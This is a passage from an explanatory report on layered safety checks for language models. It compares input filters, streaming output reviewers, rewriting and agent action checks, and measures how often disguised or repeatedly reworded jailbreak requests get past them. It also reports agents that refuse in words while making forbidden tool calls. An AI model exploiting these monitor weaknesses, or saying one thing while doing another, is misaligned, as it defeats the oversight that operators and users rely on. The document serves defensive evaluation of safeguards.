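The test set in *SingProbe Technical Report* is more useful here. It has 210 hand-checked examples, including refusals of harmful requests and harmless openings that lead to either safe or unsafe text. The 8B Stream model gave a harmful token a higher score than a harmless one 86.8% of the time, compared with 95.5% on an older test. Ant Group's probe scored about 96% on both, but Ant Group also built the new test, so the comparison deserves some caution. Kavumba and colleagues found that the same Stream model flagged only 4.6% of the safe answers in XSTest, where a reviewer that mostly judged the request should do badly. The model probably does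 read the answers, but it locates the harm less precisely than ordinary tests suggest.

### What HaloGuard 2.0 still misses

Across all six benchmarks, the released model misses 19.5% of unsafe answers and flags 14.3% of safe ones. That false positive rate would be far too high for live traffic, but the benchmarks contain many borderline cases, and ordinary conversations should trigger far fewer false alarms.

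HaloGuard 2.0 is weakest on WildGuardTest, which mixes adversarial requests with everyday ones and is the benchmark closest to the problem of disguised requests. It misses 30.1% of the unsafe answers there, slightly more than the 28.7% that the first version missed. F1 rose from 58.9 to 71.9 entirely because false alarms fell from 14.1% of safe answers to 4.9%.

HaloGuard 1.0, the input filter, has an F1 of 95.9 on the requests in WildGuardTest, while HaloGuard 2.0 has 71.9 on the answers. The filter also scores higher on HarmBench (98.7 to 96.4) and Aegis 2.0 (87.9 to 83.5). This is further evidence against the idea that answers are generally easier to judge than requests. The comparison is rough, because the two models are scored against different labels and only 16.7% of the WildGuardTest answers are unsafe, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. But the low share of unsafe answers doesn't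 explain why HaloGuard 2.0 misses 30% of them.

The more important question is whether the reviewer catches the violations that the filter misses. *HaloGuard 2.0* doesn't report how many of these it catches and leaves joint testing of the two models to future work. Astroware does run a weekly competition in which outsiders attack both layers together. Curators decide which layer should have stopped each successful attack, and the attack becomes training data for that layer.

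### Other languages

For languages other than English, the developers trained a separate model on about 1.06 million conversations in 17 languages. Its average F1 on a benchmark of translated and natural conversations is 83.1, but this hides large differences:

| Language | F1 | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.1 | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Thai | 73.9 | 12.0% | 10.0% |
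| Hindi | 64.2 | 22.2% | 12.8% |

A Hindi speaker is therefore nearly five times as likely as an English speaker to receive an unsafe answer that the reviewer missed, and would also see more good answers blocked.

The multilingual training data had no onsets, so the developers labelled every unsafe answer as unsafe from its first token. The same pattern had taught the English model to judge the request instead of the answer. Many of the requests have several different answers, which may have reduced the problem, but there are no matched-pair results to confirm this.

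Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B scores lower on the same benchmark, at 75.8, but its scores vary less between languages. With controversial answers counted as unsafe, its F1 ranges from 73.0 in Japanese to 76.8 in Russian among the nine languages that Zhao and colleagues list separately, which don't include Thai or Hindi. Larger models seem to handle less common languages better. On a test of offensive requests, the 0.6B Stream model scored 91.1 in English and averaged 61.5 across 30 less common languages, while the 8B model scored 92.6 and averaged 81.9.

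### What the user sees before the stop, and the cost

A streaming reviewer that flags harm only when it appears can't raise an alarm until the drafting model has written some harmful text. If the application shows each token immediately, the user can read everything written between the start of the harmful text and the alarm. *HaloGuard 2.0* recommends holding back a short stretch of text for the most severe policies, but doesn't measure how much typically leaks. Yu and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence design avoids most of this leakage by showing each sentence only after it passes review.

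Zhao and colleagues tried a similar approach with a buffer of 40 tokens. When the 4B Stream model flagged the text, the system went back and had the drafting model try again, up to five times. One judge model rated 47.5% of the answers safe without this system and 85.7% with it. The retries added about 70 tokens to the user's wait on average, or just under a second at the drafting speed of 80 tokens a second used in earlier examples. The buffer would delay the first words by another half a second.

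HaloGuard 2.0 uses 0.37 milliseconds of chip time per token when a single H100, an Nvidia accelerator chip, checks 64 answers at once. Each verdict takes much longer to arrive, because a round of checking takes 23.7 milliseconds and covers one token from each answer. The reviewer can therefore check about 42 tokens a second in each answer. A drafting model that writes 80 tokens a second would soon get ahead of the reviewer unless the operator slowed the display or had the reviewer take in two tokens at a time.

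The developers expect that standard optimisation would cut the delay substantially when the chip checks only one answer. Kavumba and colleagues found that the reviewers they tested took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough to keep up. Ant Group's probe adds less than 0.5% to the time the drafting model takes to write each token.

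## Screening the request, the answer or both: Microsoft's comparison

HaloGuard's developers left joint testing of their input filter and reviewer to future work. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with a different filter. The team, from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, put one filter on the request, the answer or both, and scored what the user finally saw. Their main filter was Azure AI Content Safety, a commercial Microsoft classifier. It doesn't read an operator's constitution, but where to put the check is a question for any reviewer. Microsoft already screens both the request and the answer in its Azure OpenAI service.

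### Scoring what the user sees

Annotators wrote 1,250 English requests about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and made about half of them harmful. GPT-4 answered 289 and GPT-5.1 answered the rest, with outside filtering switched off. People then rated every request and answer as safe, low, medium or high in each category. A text counted as harmful if any category was rated medium or high, and the filter blocked at the same threshold.

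Since every request had an answer, the team could work out what each arrangement would have shown or blocked. They used two main measures:

Usefulness = safe, relevant answers shown / all turns

Harmful Exposure = harmful answers shown / all turns

A turn is one request and whatever the user gets back. The input filter let through 16 harmful answers and the answer check let through 30. Harmful answers were still a similar share of the answers shown, at 2.55% behind the input filter and 2.65% behind the answer check, because the input filter blocked so many requests that far fewer answers were shown.

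A refusal can count as useful if it addresses what the user asked. A bare "I can't assist with that request" doesn't count, and neither does the filter's standard block message.

### One filter in three places

| Where the filter runs | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure | Turns blocked | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% | 46 |
| Request only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% | 16 |
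| Answer only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% | 30 |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% | 12 |

Filtering the request roughly halved Usefulness, although the filter judged requests well. It flagged 94% of the 618 harmful requests and only 41 of the 632 harmless ones. But GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 also answered 94% of the harmful requests safely, and 592 of the 622 turns that the input filter blocked would have ended in a safe answer. For example, one request contained only an ableist insult, and GPT-5.1 replied calmly and offered to help.

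Most users would notice less of a difference between the input filter and the answer check than the gap of 38 percentage points suggests, though. The input filter would have deprived users of 577 useful answers, but at least 536 of those responded to harmful requests. Many were presumably refusals, so the user would have got a standard refusal instead of a well-worded one. How much the loss of the others matters depends on the subject, and someone who writes about self-harm may badly need the careful answer. Among the harmless requests, the input filter blocked 6.5%, the answer check 4.1% and the two together 10.3%.

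The answer check also looks good because the drafting models had already refused most of the harmful requests. A model that refused less reliably would pass far more harmful answers to the check, which missed 30 of the 46 it received here.

The drafting models' mistakes also overlapped with the input filter's. At least 7 of the 37 harmful requests that the filter missed (19%) drew a harmful answer, compared with at most 5% of those it flagged. A request that gets past the filter seems more likely than average to get past the model's training too, perhaps because the same unclear wording causes both errors.

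Even a perfect input filter would have left some harm, because nine of the 46 harmful answers came from harmless requests. One request merely stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument from early modern Europe. GPT-4 replied with a description of how it crushes fingers, and the annotators rated that as medium violence. (The example also shows how mild much of the "harm" is here. Only seven of the 46 answers reached the high level.)

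Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-5 wrote new answers, a small open classifier served as the filter, and language models graded the results.

| Where the filter runs | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure | Turns blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 95.79% | 1.33% | 0% |
| Request only | 84.31% | 0.28% | 12.84% |
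| Answer only | 92.55% | 0.62% | 4.07% |
| Both | 83.20% | 0.19% | 14.04% |

The arrangements rank in the same order. About half of these prompts came from the input filter's training data, so the overall result overstates how well the filter works on new prompts. It stopped 34 of 38 harmful answers on that half and 25 of 37 on the unseen half, where the order of the arrangements also held.

### What the second check added

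In the human-labelled test, 16 harmful answers got through with the input filter alone and 12 got through with both checks. The answer check therefore stopped 4 of the 16, an incremental catch rate of 25%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%. The answer check also blocked 25 safe, relevant answers, so only about one in seven of its extra blocks was right.

The result depends heavily on the severity level at which a text counts as harmful, which is set the same way for the annotators' labels and the filter. The counts below for the low and high levels come from rounded percentages.

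| Test | No filter | Request only | Answer only | Both | Stopped by the second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled, low and above | 141 | 46 | 46 | 27 | 19 of 46 (41%) |
| Human-labelled, medium and above | 46 | 16 | 30 | 12 | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Human-labelled, high only | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 of 5 |
| ToxicChat | 75 | 16 | 35 | 11 | 5 of 16 (31%) |

At the high level, the answer check blocked 22 answers but missed all seven that the annotators rated high. At the low level, it caught two thirds of the harmful answers, but Usefulness with the answer check alone fell to 53%.

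The gain may be modest because the team used the same filter twice, so both checks may miss the same kinds of harmful content, or because the filter is poor at classifying answers. At the medium level, it caught 94% of harmful requests but only 16 of 46 harmful answers (35%).

The second reason seems to matter more. If the two checks had erred independently, the answer check would have stopped 35% of the 16 remaining answers, or between five and six, but it stopped four. On ToxicChat, it would have stopped between eight and nine, but it stopped five. The error correlations are 0.15 and 0.23, well below the 0.39 that Kohli measured between model judges. The two checks' errors overlap somewhat, but removing the overlap entirely would have stopped only one or two more harmful answers in the human-labelled test.

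The filter may have trouble with answers because it was built for shorter text. Hu and colleagues point out that both of their filters suit short, prompt-like text, and the ToxicChat filter was trained only on prompts. The human-labelled requests averaged 19 words and the answers 205, so the filter could easily miss a harmful sentence in an answer. A reviewer built for long answers might do much better, but the study doesn't test one. Repeating a filter can help even less than this. On deliberately disguised requests, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports second-check rates of 3.1% and 13.7% for two common filters.

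Using two different kinds of check could reduce the overlap in what they miss. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When Yang paired one of these judges with 174 text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% on their own, only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

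Yang also found that a check's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the judges had let through. The rules depended on familiar material, since they missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection they weren't written for. Yang didn't test the rules against an attacker who adapted to them.

### Choosing a placement under a ceiling

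Hu and colleagues suggest that an operator set a ceiling on Harmful Exposure and then choose the most useful arrangement that stays under it. On the human-labelled test, the choice without rewriting would be:

| Highest acceptable exposure | Best placement |
|---|---|
| 2.40% or more | Answer only |
| From 1.28% to just under 2.40% | Request only |
| From 0.96% to just under 1.28% | Both |
| Below 0.96% | None of the three |

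The rule is sensible, but these cut-offs are much less exact than they look. The 95% interval for the answer check runs from 1.69% to 3.41%, and 12 and 16 harmful answers are too close to tell apart reliably. An operator also can't apply these numbers to a real product, where far fewer requests are harmful.

In the team's two-day replay of 150,454 real production requests, the answer check alone blocked 172 turns and both checks together blocked 224, converting their percentages to counts. The input filter therefore added 52 blocks, 38 of them on harmless requests, and prevented about two harmful answers. Around 118 harmful answers still got through. An automatic grader judged which requests and answers were harmful, because privacy rules kept people from reading the conversations, and a difference of two could easily be grading error. Still, the choice of placement seems to change very little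 in absolute terms on ordinary traffic.

### Rewriting instead of blocking

A block discards a whole answer even if the filter objected to one phrase. In a fourth arrangement, Hu and colleagues screened only the answer and tried to replace whatever the filter flagged:

1. A router decides from the request whether to attempt a safe rewrite or to write a contextual refusal, which explains the refusal and suggests something safer.
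2. Another router identifies the subject, which helps select the instructions for the new answer.
3. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, writes the new answer.
4. The original filter checks it once. If the filter flags it again, the user gets the standard block message.

Of the 120 flagged answers in the human-labelled test, the system sent 37 for rewriting and 83 for refusal. The filter passed 117 of the new answers, and human reviewers judged all of them safe and relevant. Usefulness rose from 85.68% to 95.04%, and blocks fell from 9.60% of turns to 0.24%. Harmful Exposure stayed at 2.40% because the filter had never flagged the 30 harmful answers still shown, so no rewriter could have fixed them.

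On ToxicChat, Usefulness rose from 92.55% to 95.99% and blocks fell from 4.07% to 0.50%. The same 35 harmful answers again got through.

Rewriting mostly compensated for the filter's false alarms. Only 16 of the 120 flagged answers were harmful, and the other 104 were safe and relevant. So at least 67 of the 83 refusals replaced a good answer, yet those refusals count as successes under the Usefulness measure. In one case, the drafting model responded to a claim that Hindus are less intelligent by explaining why it was false. The filter flagged this answer, and the user got a shorter message that called the request a policy violation and suggested looking at evidence on education and income. The annotators gave both versions the top relevance score.

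Rewrites can also become vague. Someone who asked about fetish dating apps got advice about "alternative lifestyles" that named no apps, although the advice on privacy and safe meetings was sensible.

The re-check is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the team had optimised the rewriter's instructions against the same filter. For ToxicChat, the optimiser scored each new answer roughly as

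reward = 0.6 × passes the filter + 0.3 × relevance + 0.1 × harmlessness

with large penalties for clearly harmful answers. A rewriter tuned this way could learn which wording the filter accepts without making its answers any safer. The human review of 117 answers found no sign of this, which is reassuring. On ToxicChat, however, only language models graded the results.

### Lost crisis information

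Hu and colleagues read 109 of the new answers closely. The rewrites averaged 248 words, down from 382, and the contextual refusals averaged 61, down from 326. In some self-harm cases, the new answer left out a hotline or other crisis information that the original had included. The records don't show how often this happened.

This is probably the most worrying result in the study, and neither main measure reflects it, because an answer without a hotline can still be safe and relevant by the annotators' definitions. The filter may contribute to the loss if it tends to flag passages that both mention suicide and say where to get help. Hu and colleagues recommend special safeguards for support information. A rule that copies any hotline from the draft into the new answer would be an obvious first step.

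*CR4T* (2026), a paper on chatbots for adolescents, favours rewriting over blocking because a rewrite can offer guidance and keep the conversation going. But it criticises most existing rewriters for relying on broad policy categories that ignore a user's age and vulnerability, and the missing hotlines fit that criticism.

### How long a rewrite takes

Choosing the route and writing the new answer took 0.47 seconds on average with probes as routers, and 13.8 seconds with GPT-5-mini as the router. Nearly all of the 13.8 seconds went to routing. Having Qwen3-4B route and rewrite in one call took about 1.5 seconds. With GPT-5, a larger model, as the rewriter, the process took more than 17 seconds even with probes. In the ToxicChat version, the probes read the activations of Qwen3-4B instead of the drafting model's.

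Only flagged turns incur this delay, so the average over all turns is

0.467 seconds × 9.6% ≈ 0.045 seconds

At the production replay's rate of 0.11% flagged, it would be about half a millisecond.

These figures leave out the time taken by the original draft, both filter calls, and any queueing under load. A call to the Azure filter over the network averaged between 1.07 and 2.22 seconds. A rewritten answer needs two calls, which could add roughly 2 to 4 seconds, several times as long as the rewrite itself. Much of this is network time, which an operator could avoid by running the filter next to the drafting model. The small ToxicChat filter took 12 milliseconds per answer when it processed answers in batches on a local chip.

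*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) gives end-to-end timings for a security tool that uses a language model to check both input and output. Requests that the input check blocked took about half a second, while those that passed took 10 to 15 seconds because they needed three model calls in a row.

### Agents that act before the check

Hu and colleagues tested single questions and answers, where the reply has no effect until the user reads it. An AI agent, however, can send a payment or change a record before it writes its final answer. Blocking or rewriting that answer after a check does not undo the action.

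The final answer may not reveal the problem. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools and asked them to do forbidden things. One model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it was calling the tools to fetch and export clinical data. Even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised, Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 cases in which a model refused in words but made a forbidden call anyway. An answer check would pass these responses because their text is a polite refusal.

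Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found something similar in five open models. They took harmful requests that a model had refused in plain chat and gave it matching versions with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of these led to an unsafe tool call. These versions also named the tools to use, so the wording may account for part of the effect. But the result undermines the main argument for checking only the answer, that the drafting model will safely handle most harmful requests by itself.

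An input filter helps only if it finishes before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide to its software for building agents, input checks run alongside the agent by default to save time, so the agent may already have used a tool when the check fires. Operators can make the agent wait for the check. In *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI advises putting a check next to any tool that has side effects. Microsoft offers checks on tool calls and tool results, both still in preview. If an agent has controls only on the user's input and the final output, those steps are not scanned. The arrangement with the lowest exposure in Hu and colleagues' test would therefore leave an agent's actions unchecked.

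Checking every action takes time, so *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a reviewer that runs once, just before the agent replies. It sees the whole record of tool calls, so it can recognise a harmful action behind an innocent answer, but only after the agent has acted. The delay from checking earlier depends mostly on the reviewer's speed. Over 20 tool calls, a reviewer as fast as *Persona Guardrail*'s, which takes a median of about 25 milliseconds, would add about half a second. A reviewer as slow as the Azure calls over the network would add 21 to 44 seconds, so an operator would probably use it only for the few tools that can do lasting damage.

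## What an output check catches after an input filter has missed a disguised request

In Microsoft's comparison, the answer check stopped 4 of the 16 harmful answers that got past the input filter, but the test wasn't designed around disguised requests. The answer to a disguised request may reveal what the user concealed. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) illustrates this with a guard model that passes a request as safe, then flags it when given the answer too. Measuring how often this happens requires running the same requests through both checks.

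### Calculating the catch rate

If a study reports how many harmful requests pass the input filter and how many pass both checks, then

incremental catch rate = 1 − (share passing both checks / share passing the input filter)

If 40 of 100 harmful requests pass the filter and 10 pass both checks, the reviewer has stopped 30 of 40, or 75%.

This works only if the drafting model answers nearly every request. If it refuses 25 of those 40, even a perfect reviewer would stop only the other 15, because it should pass refusals, and the formula would give 38%. A low figure can mean either that the reviewer missed violations or that there were few to catch.

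The problem affects one of the broadest studies of disguised requests, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team used 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless counterparts, and applied several filters to both the requests and the drafting models' answers. Nearly every technique they tested was detected by at least one filter, but it may not have been the same filter each time, and an operator who ran all of them would also get all their false alarms. The study's raw detection rates for answers include prompts that the drafting model refused, so the formula is informative only for models that usually complied.

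*GuardrailAgent* avoids this problem by counting only disguised requests that drew a confirmed unsafe answer. It then measures what share of the input filter's misses the output check catches. The low rates mentioned earlier, 3.1% and 13.7% for two common filters, therefore reflect real failures to recognise harmful answers.

The incremental catch rate also depends on the input filter. On two of the test sets in *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of such checks, three specialised detectors each caught under 7% of attacks. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 92%, but it and another filter flagged 41% to 64% of the harmless prompts. A reviewer behind one of the weak detectors would receive almost every attack, including the easy ones. Behind Lakera Guard, it would receive only the 8% that were hardest to detect, so its incremental catch rate would probably be lower, even though the whole system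 would let less through.

### Three tests that separate the layers

Three studies give enough detail to count what the reviewer added. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) marked the user's text as data and added a safety reminder in every prompt, instead of using an input filter. The drafting model then reread its own answer in a fresh prompt, without the request, and gave a one-word verdict.

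*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) used Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, to check both requests and answers. Jev blocked requests that scored at least 0.9 for harmfulness and let those below 0.3 through without further review. For scores in between, the drafting model wrote an answer and Jev judged the answer alone.

The third test comes from *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, by Tyler Slater. In his system, the reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the request and answer together and blocks the answer if it finds a violation. The system learns input rules from the violations GPT-4o finds.

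The counts for Bayoumi and colleagues come from rounded percentages.

| Test | First layer | Got past it | Stopped by the reviewer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayoumi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Hardened prompt | 55 harmful answers | 26 | 47% |
| Bayoumi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Hardened prompt | 18 harmful answers | 6 | 33% |
| Cognetti and Krishnamachari | Jev | 47 answers to harmful requests | 7 | 15% |
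| Slater, unseen requests | Learned rules | 82 answers to harmful requests | 81 | 99% |
| Slater, second test | Llama Guard 4 and learned rules | 36 answers to harmful requests | 36 | 100% |

These tests mostly used plain harmful requests, so the table doesn't show how the reviewers would handle disguised ones. The results still vary widely, partly because the studies counted different things.

Bayoumi and colleagues had a separate classifier decide which answers were harmful, so their figures are the closest to true incremental catch rates. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of roughly 35% to 60% for Qwen and 16% to 56% for Llama, so there is no clear difference between the two models. The reviewer raised relatively few false alarms. On 250 safe requests worded to look dangerous, the full Qwen system refused 49, 16 of them because of the reviewer. The full Llama system refused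 64, 4 of them because of the reviewer. The hardened prompt caused most of the other refusals.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari's 15% probably understates how well Jev recognises harmful answers. Jev never reviewed 11 of the 47, because those requests had scored below 0.3. Some of the rest may have been harmless, since the study counted any answer that wasn't a refusal. One of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model and found that 6 were safe.

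Jev's review of the answers also blocked 6 safe ones, so only 7 of its 13 blocks were right. Its main benefit was that the input filter could be less strict. With the input filter alone, blocking at a score of 0.5, the system refused 27 of 250 safe requests. With a looser filter and the answer review, it refused 10. For example, the strict filter blocked "What is suicide?", but the looser system let the model answer, and Jev gave the answer a harmfulness score of 0.03. However, the number of harmful requests answered rose from 17 to 40 out of 720.

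But retuning the input filter worked even better. When the researchers set it to refuse the same 10 safe requests without any answer review, about 33 harmful requests got an answer instead of 40. Retuning both checks reduced this to about 28. When they chose thresholds on part of the data and tested them on the rest, the best two-check policy didn't use the answer review. An operator should tune the input filter before paying for a second check, or they may credit the reviewer for fixing a badly chosen threshold.

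### Was the near-perfect reviewer reading the answer?

Slater's reviewer, GPT-4o, looks far better than the others. It is much larger than the reviewers Bayoumi and colleagues used and was given both the request and the answer, so some of its advantage is probably real. In the second test, Meta's Llama Guard 4 missed 41 of 520 harmful requests. Newly learned rules blocked 5 of those, and GPT-4o stopped the answers to the other 36.

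GPT-4o also decided what counted as a violation. The study assumes that the undefended drafting model fails on every harmful request, and it doesn't report an independent check of the answers. If the drafting model had replied with harmless nonsense and GPT-4o had blocked it, the study would have counted that as a success.

Slater tested GPT-4o separately on 400 examples. It flagged all 200 violating answers and wrongly flagged 8 of the 200 safe ones, mostly answers to questions about sensitive subjects. But the test paired every harmful request with a compliant answer and every harmless request with a safe one, so a reviewer that judged only the request could have scored the same. HaloGuard's developers used matched pairs to find this fault, and including harmful requests with refusals would have helped rule it out here.

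The study's false positive rates are doubtful too. Llama Guard 4 flagged 43% of the supposedly harmless requests, whereas *GuardrailAgent* reports a rate of 0.1% for the same model on a different harmless set. Slater took the harmless requests from HH-RLHF, which also contains prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers (the *Reflect* experiments used such prompts). If some of these ended up in Slater's harmless set, Llama Guard 4 may have been right to flag them.

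### Turning catches into input rules

Slater's system starts without any input rules. Each time the reviewer stops an answer, GPT-4 Turbo writes a rule intended to block similar requests in future:

1. It receives the request, the answer and the reviewer's reasons.
2. It writes either a text pattern, which looks for certain words near each other, or a similarity rule, which blocks requests whose meaning is close enough to the original.
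3. The system activates the rule immediately, and staff can switch it off later.

Writing a rule takes about two seconds, but it happens in the background, so the user doesn't wait. Checking a request against the learned rules then takes milliseconds, while a GPT-4o review of an answer takes about a second.

To test whether the rules worked on new requests, Slater let the system learn from 260 harmful requests, froze its 159 rules and tried another 260. The rules blocked 178 of the new requests (68.5%), and GPT-4o stopped the answers to 81 of the remaining 82. Only 45 of the rules ever fired. Both sets came from AdvBench, a collection of direct harmful instructions, so the new requests may have resembled the old ones.

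In separate runs on all 520 requests, a system with only text patterns blocked 279 at the input and flagged 5% of the harmless requests, while a system with only similarity rules blocked 36 and flagged none. One of the text patterns came from a request about picking a lock, and it would also block a request from someone locked out of their own house. The original reviewer could have read the answer and let it through, but the new rule blocks the request before an answer is written.

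Learning this way makes the decision depend again on the wording of the request, which a disguise changes, rather than on the answer. A similarity rule might recognise another version of the same request, but these rules blocked few requests, which suggests that they don't generalise well.

The rules also save little time on ordinary traffic. If 0.1% of one million requests were harmful, the rules would block 685 of them at the rates from the test on new requests, and the reviewer would have caught nearly all of those anyway. Skipping those reviews would save about 0.7 milliseconds per request on average, much less than the 11 to 15 milliseconds that the rules take. Counting review time alone, the rules would save as much time as they take only if almost 2% of requests were harmful.

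The rules flagged 2.31% of the harmless requests in that test, which would mean about 23,000 wrongly blocked requests in the million. Even if the real rate were a tenth of that, the rules would block more than three harmless requests for every harmful one. The rules make more sense for a service under heavy attack, where they also avoid the need to draft answers that the reviewer would discard. But attackers could try to provoke overly broad rules that block legitimate users, a risk that Slater acknowledges but didn't test.

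An operator can retrain the input filter instead of adding rules. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production system that monitors live traffic for failures, including familiar harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, and updates a small guard model with them within hours. The developers found that on a new kind of threat the model tends to err in one direction, either blocking too much or missing too much, so they rebalance the new training examples to correct this. A retrained model may learn something more general than a list of phrases, but it still judges the request without seeing the draft.

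### When people try again

A fixed test set gives each disguise one chance. A person whose request fails can try another wording, and the reviewer has to catch every violating draft that results. If it catches each one independently with probability *c*, then over *n* violating drafts

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − *c*^*n*

A reviewer that catches 90% would let at least one of ten violating drafts through 65% of the time.

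Bayoumi and colleagues tested this by having another language model write up to ten versions of each harmful request, with feedback after every failure. They counted the share of 300 harmful goals for which the system released a harmful answer:

| Defence | Qwen, fixed test | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed test | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
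| Safety reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| User's text marked as data only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus the reviewer | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The full system remained the best, but its failure rate on Qwen rose more than fourfold. The fixed test was also a poor guide to the other defences. On Llama, the reminder and the marking did equally well on that test, but after ten attempts the marking failed almost twice as often as the reminder.

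The failure rates are still lower than they would be if the attempts were independent. With a 9.7% chance of failure per attempt, ten independent attempts would produce at least one failure 64% of the time, compared with the observed 45%. For Llama, a 4.0% chance would give 34%, compared with the observed 11.7%. Some goals evidently stay hard to achieve however often the attacker tries.

Bayoumi and colleagues didn't run the ten-attempt test with both kinds of hardening but no reviewer, so their results give only an upper limit on how many failures the reviewer prevented. If the two kinds of hardening together work at least as well as the better one alone, the reviewer prevented at most 35 of 170 failures on Qwen (21%) and 14 of 49 on Llama (29%). The Llama difference could be due to chance. The upper limit for Qwen is less than half the 47% that the reviewer stopped in the fixed test.

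That is a disappointing result for disguised requests, but it comes from small models reviewing their own work. A trained reviewer can do much better. In Anthropic's bug bounty, one stopped roughly three quarters of what had got past the other layers, although at thresholds that led to far too many ordinary requests being refused.

Most of the attacker's gains came from having more attempts. In a smaller test of 100 goals on Qwen, an attacker that knew only that its earlier attempts had failed got past the full system on 41. An attacker that could also read the replies got past it on 48, a difference that could easily be chance. Making refusals less informative would therefore probably help little. Slowing down or suspending accounts whose answers the reviewer repeatedly blocks might help more.

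Replaying disguises that have already worked isn't an adequate test either. When Bayoumi and colleagues took the requests that beat a defended Qwen and tried them once on Llama with the same defence, only 7% worked. A reviewer could therefore do very well on disguises developed against another system and still fail against an attacker who adapts to the reviewer.

Short tests can mislead in the same way. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers tried to make models reveal secrets stored in their instructions. One defence that relied on the model leaked in 0.4% of cases over 25 rounds, but in 3.8% over 277. An output filter, used alone, prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. This was a much easier task than reviewing drafts for harmful advice, because the operator knew the secret in advance and could write a fixed rule to detect it.

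## Whether reviewers give reworded answers the same verdict

A drafting model can word the same harmful advice in many ways, so a fixed rule catches it less reliably than a secret that is always spelled the same way. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open reviewer models on reworded answers and found that rewording often reversed a verdict of "unsafe" but rarely a verdict of "safe".

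Each of these reviewers gives an answer a safety score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe. In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41. Both refusals are harmless, but the reviewer would have blocked the second. They do differ slightly in meaning, because the second implies that the request was unsafe.

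### Making and checking the paraphrases

The experiment used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection built for hate speech research. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the answers, paraphrased them and judged whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The researchers discarded the paraphrases it rejected.

Qwen was therefore checking its own output, and not very accurately. On 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning (its precision). Pinneri and Louizos report a precision of over 90%, but that holds only at a much stricter cut-off, where Qwen accepted just 6.5% of the matching pairs. Precision was probably higher in the experiment, because most of the test pairs didn't match, whereas a model asked for a paraphrase usually produces something close in meaning.

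Some rewordings that changed the meaning still got through. One printed example turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorised people in. Llama Guard 3 8B scored the first at 0.21 and the second at 0.90, but it's hard to count that difference as a failure to recognise the same meaning, because the two sentences mean different things.

The researchers also wrote some paraphrases by hand, including about 18 ways to decline a request. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of these refusals an average score above 0.95, but for at least one request, a suggestion to talk about something else scored 0.99 lower than a standard refusal. This is better evidence of a real weakness because it doesn't depend on Qwen's judgement, though such large drops were evidently rare.

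### What the label flip rate measures

The main measure is the label flip rate, the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for answers that first scored up to 0.25 (confidently unsafe), at least 0.75 (confidently safe), and in between.

| Reviewer | Confidently unsafe | In between | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
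| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The figures for unsafe answers count those where at least one paraphrase changes the verdict, so they are much higher than the chance that a single paraphrase does. The chance of a flip grows with each paraphrase, as it does for a user who keeps trying new wordings. If each of ten paraphrases independently has a 5% chance of changing the verdict, about 40% of answers will flip at least once. If the table's figures also came from ten independent paraphrases per answer, its rates of 36% to 75% would mean that a single paraphrase changes the verdict about 4% to 13% of the time.

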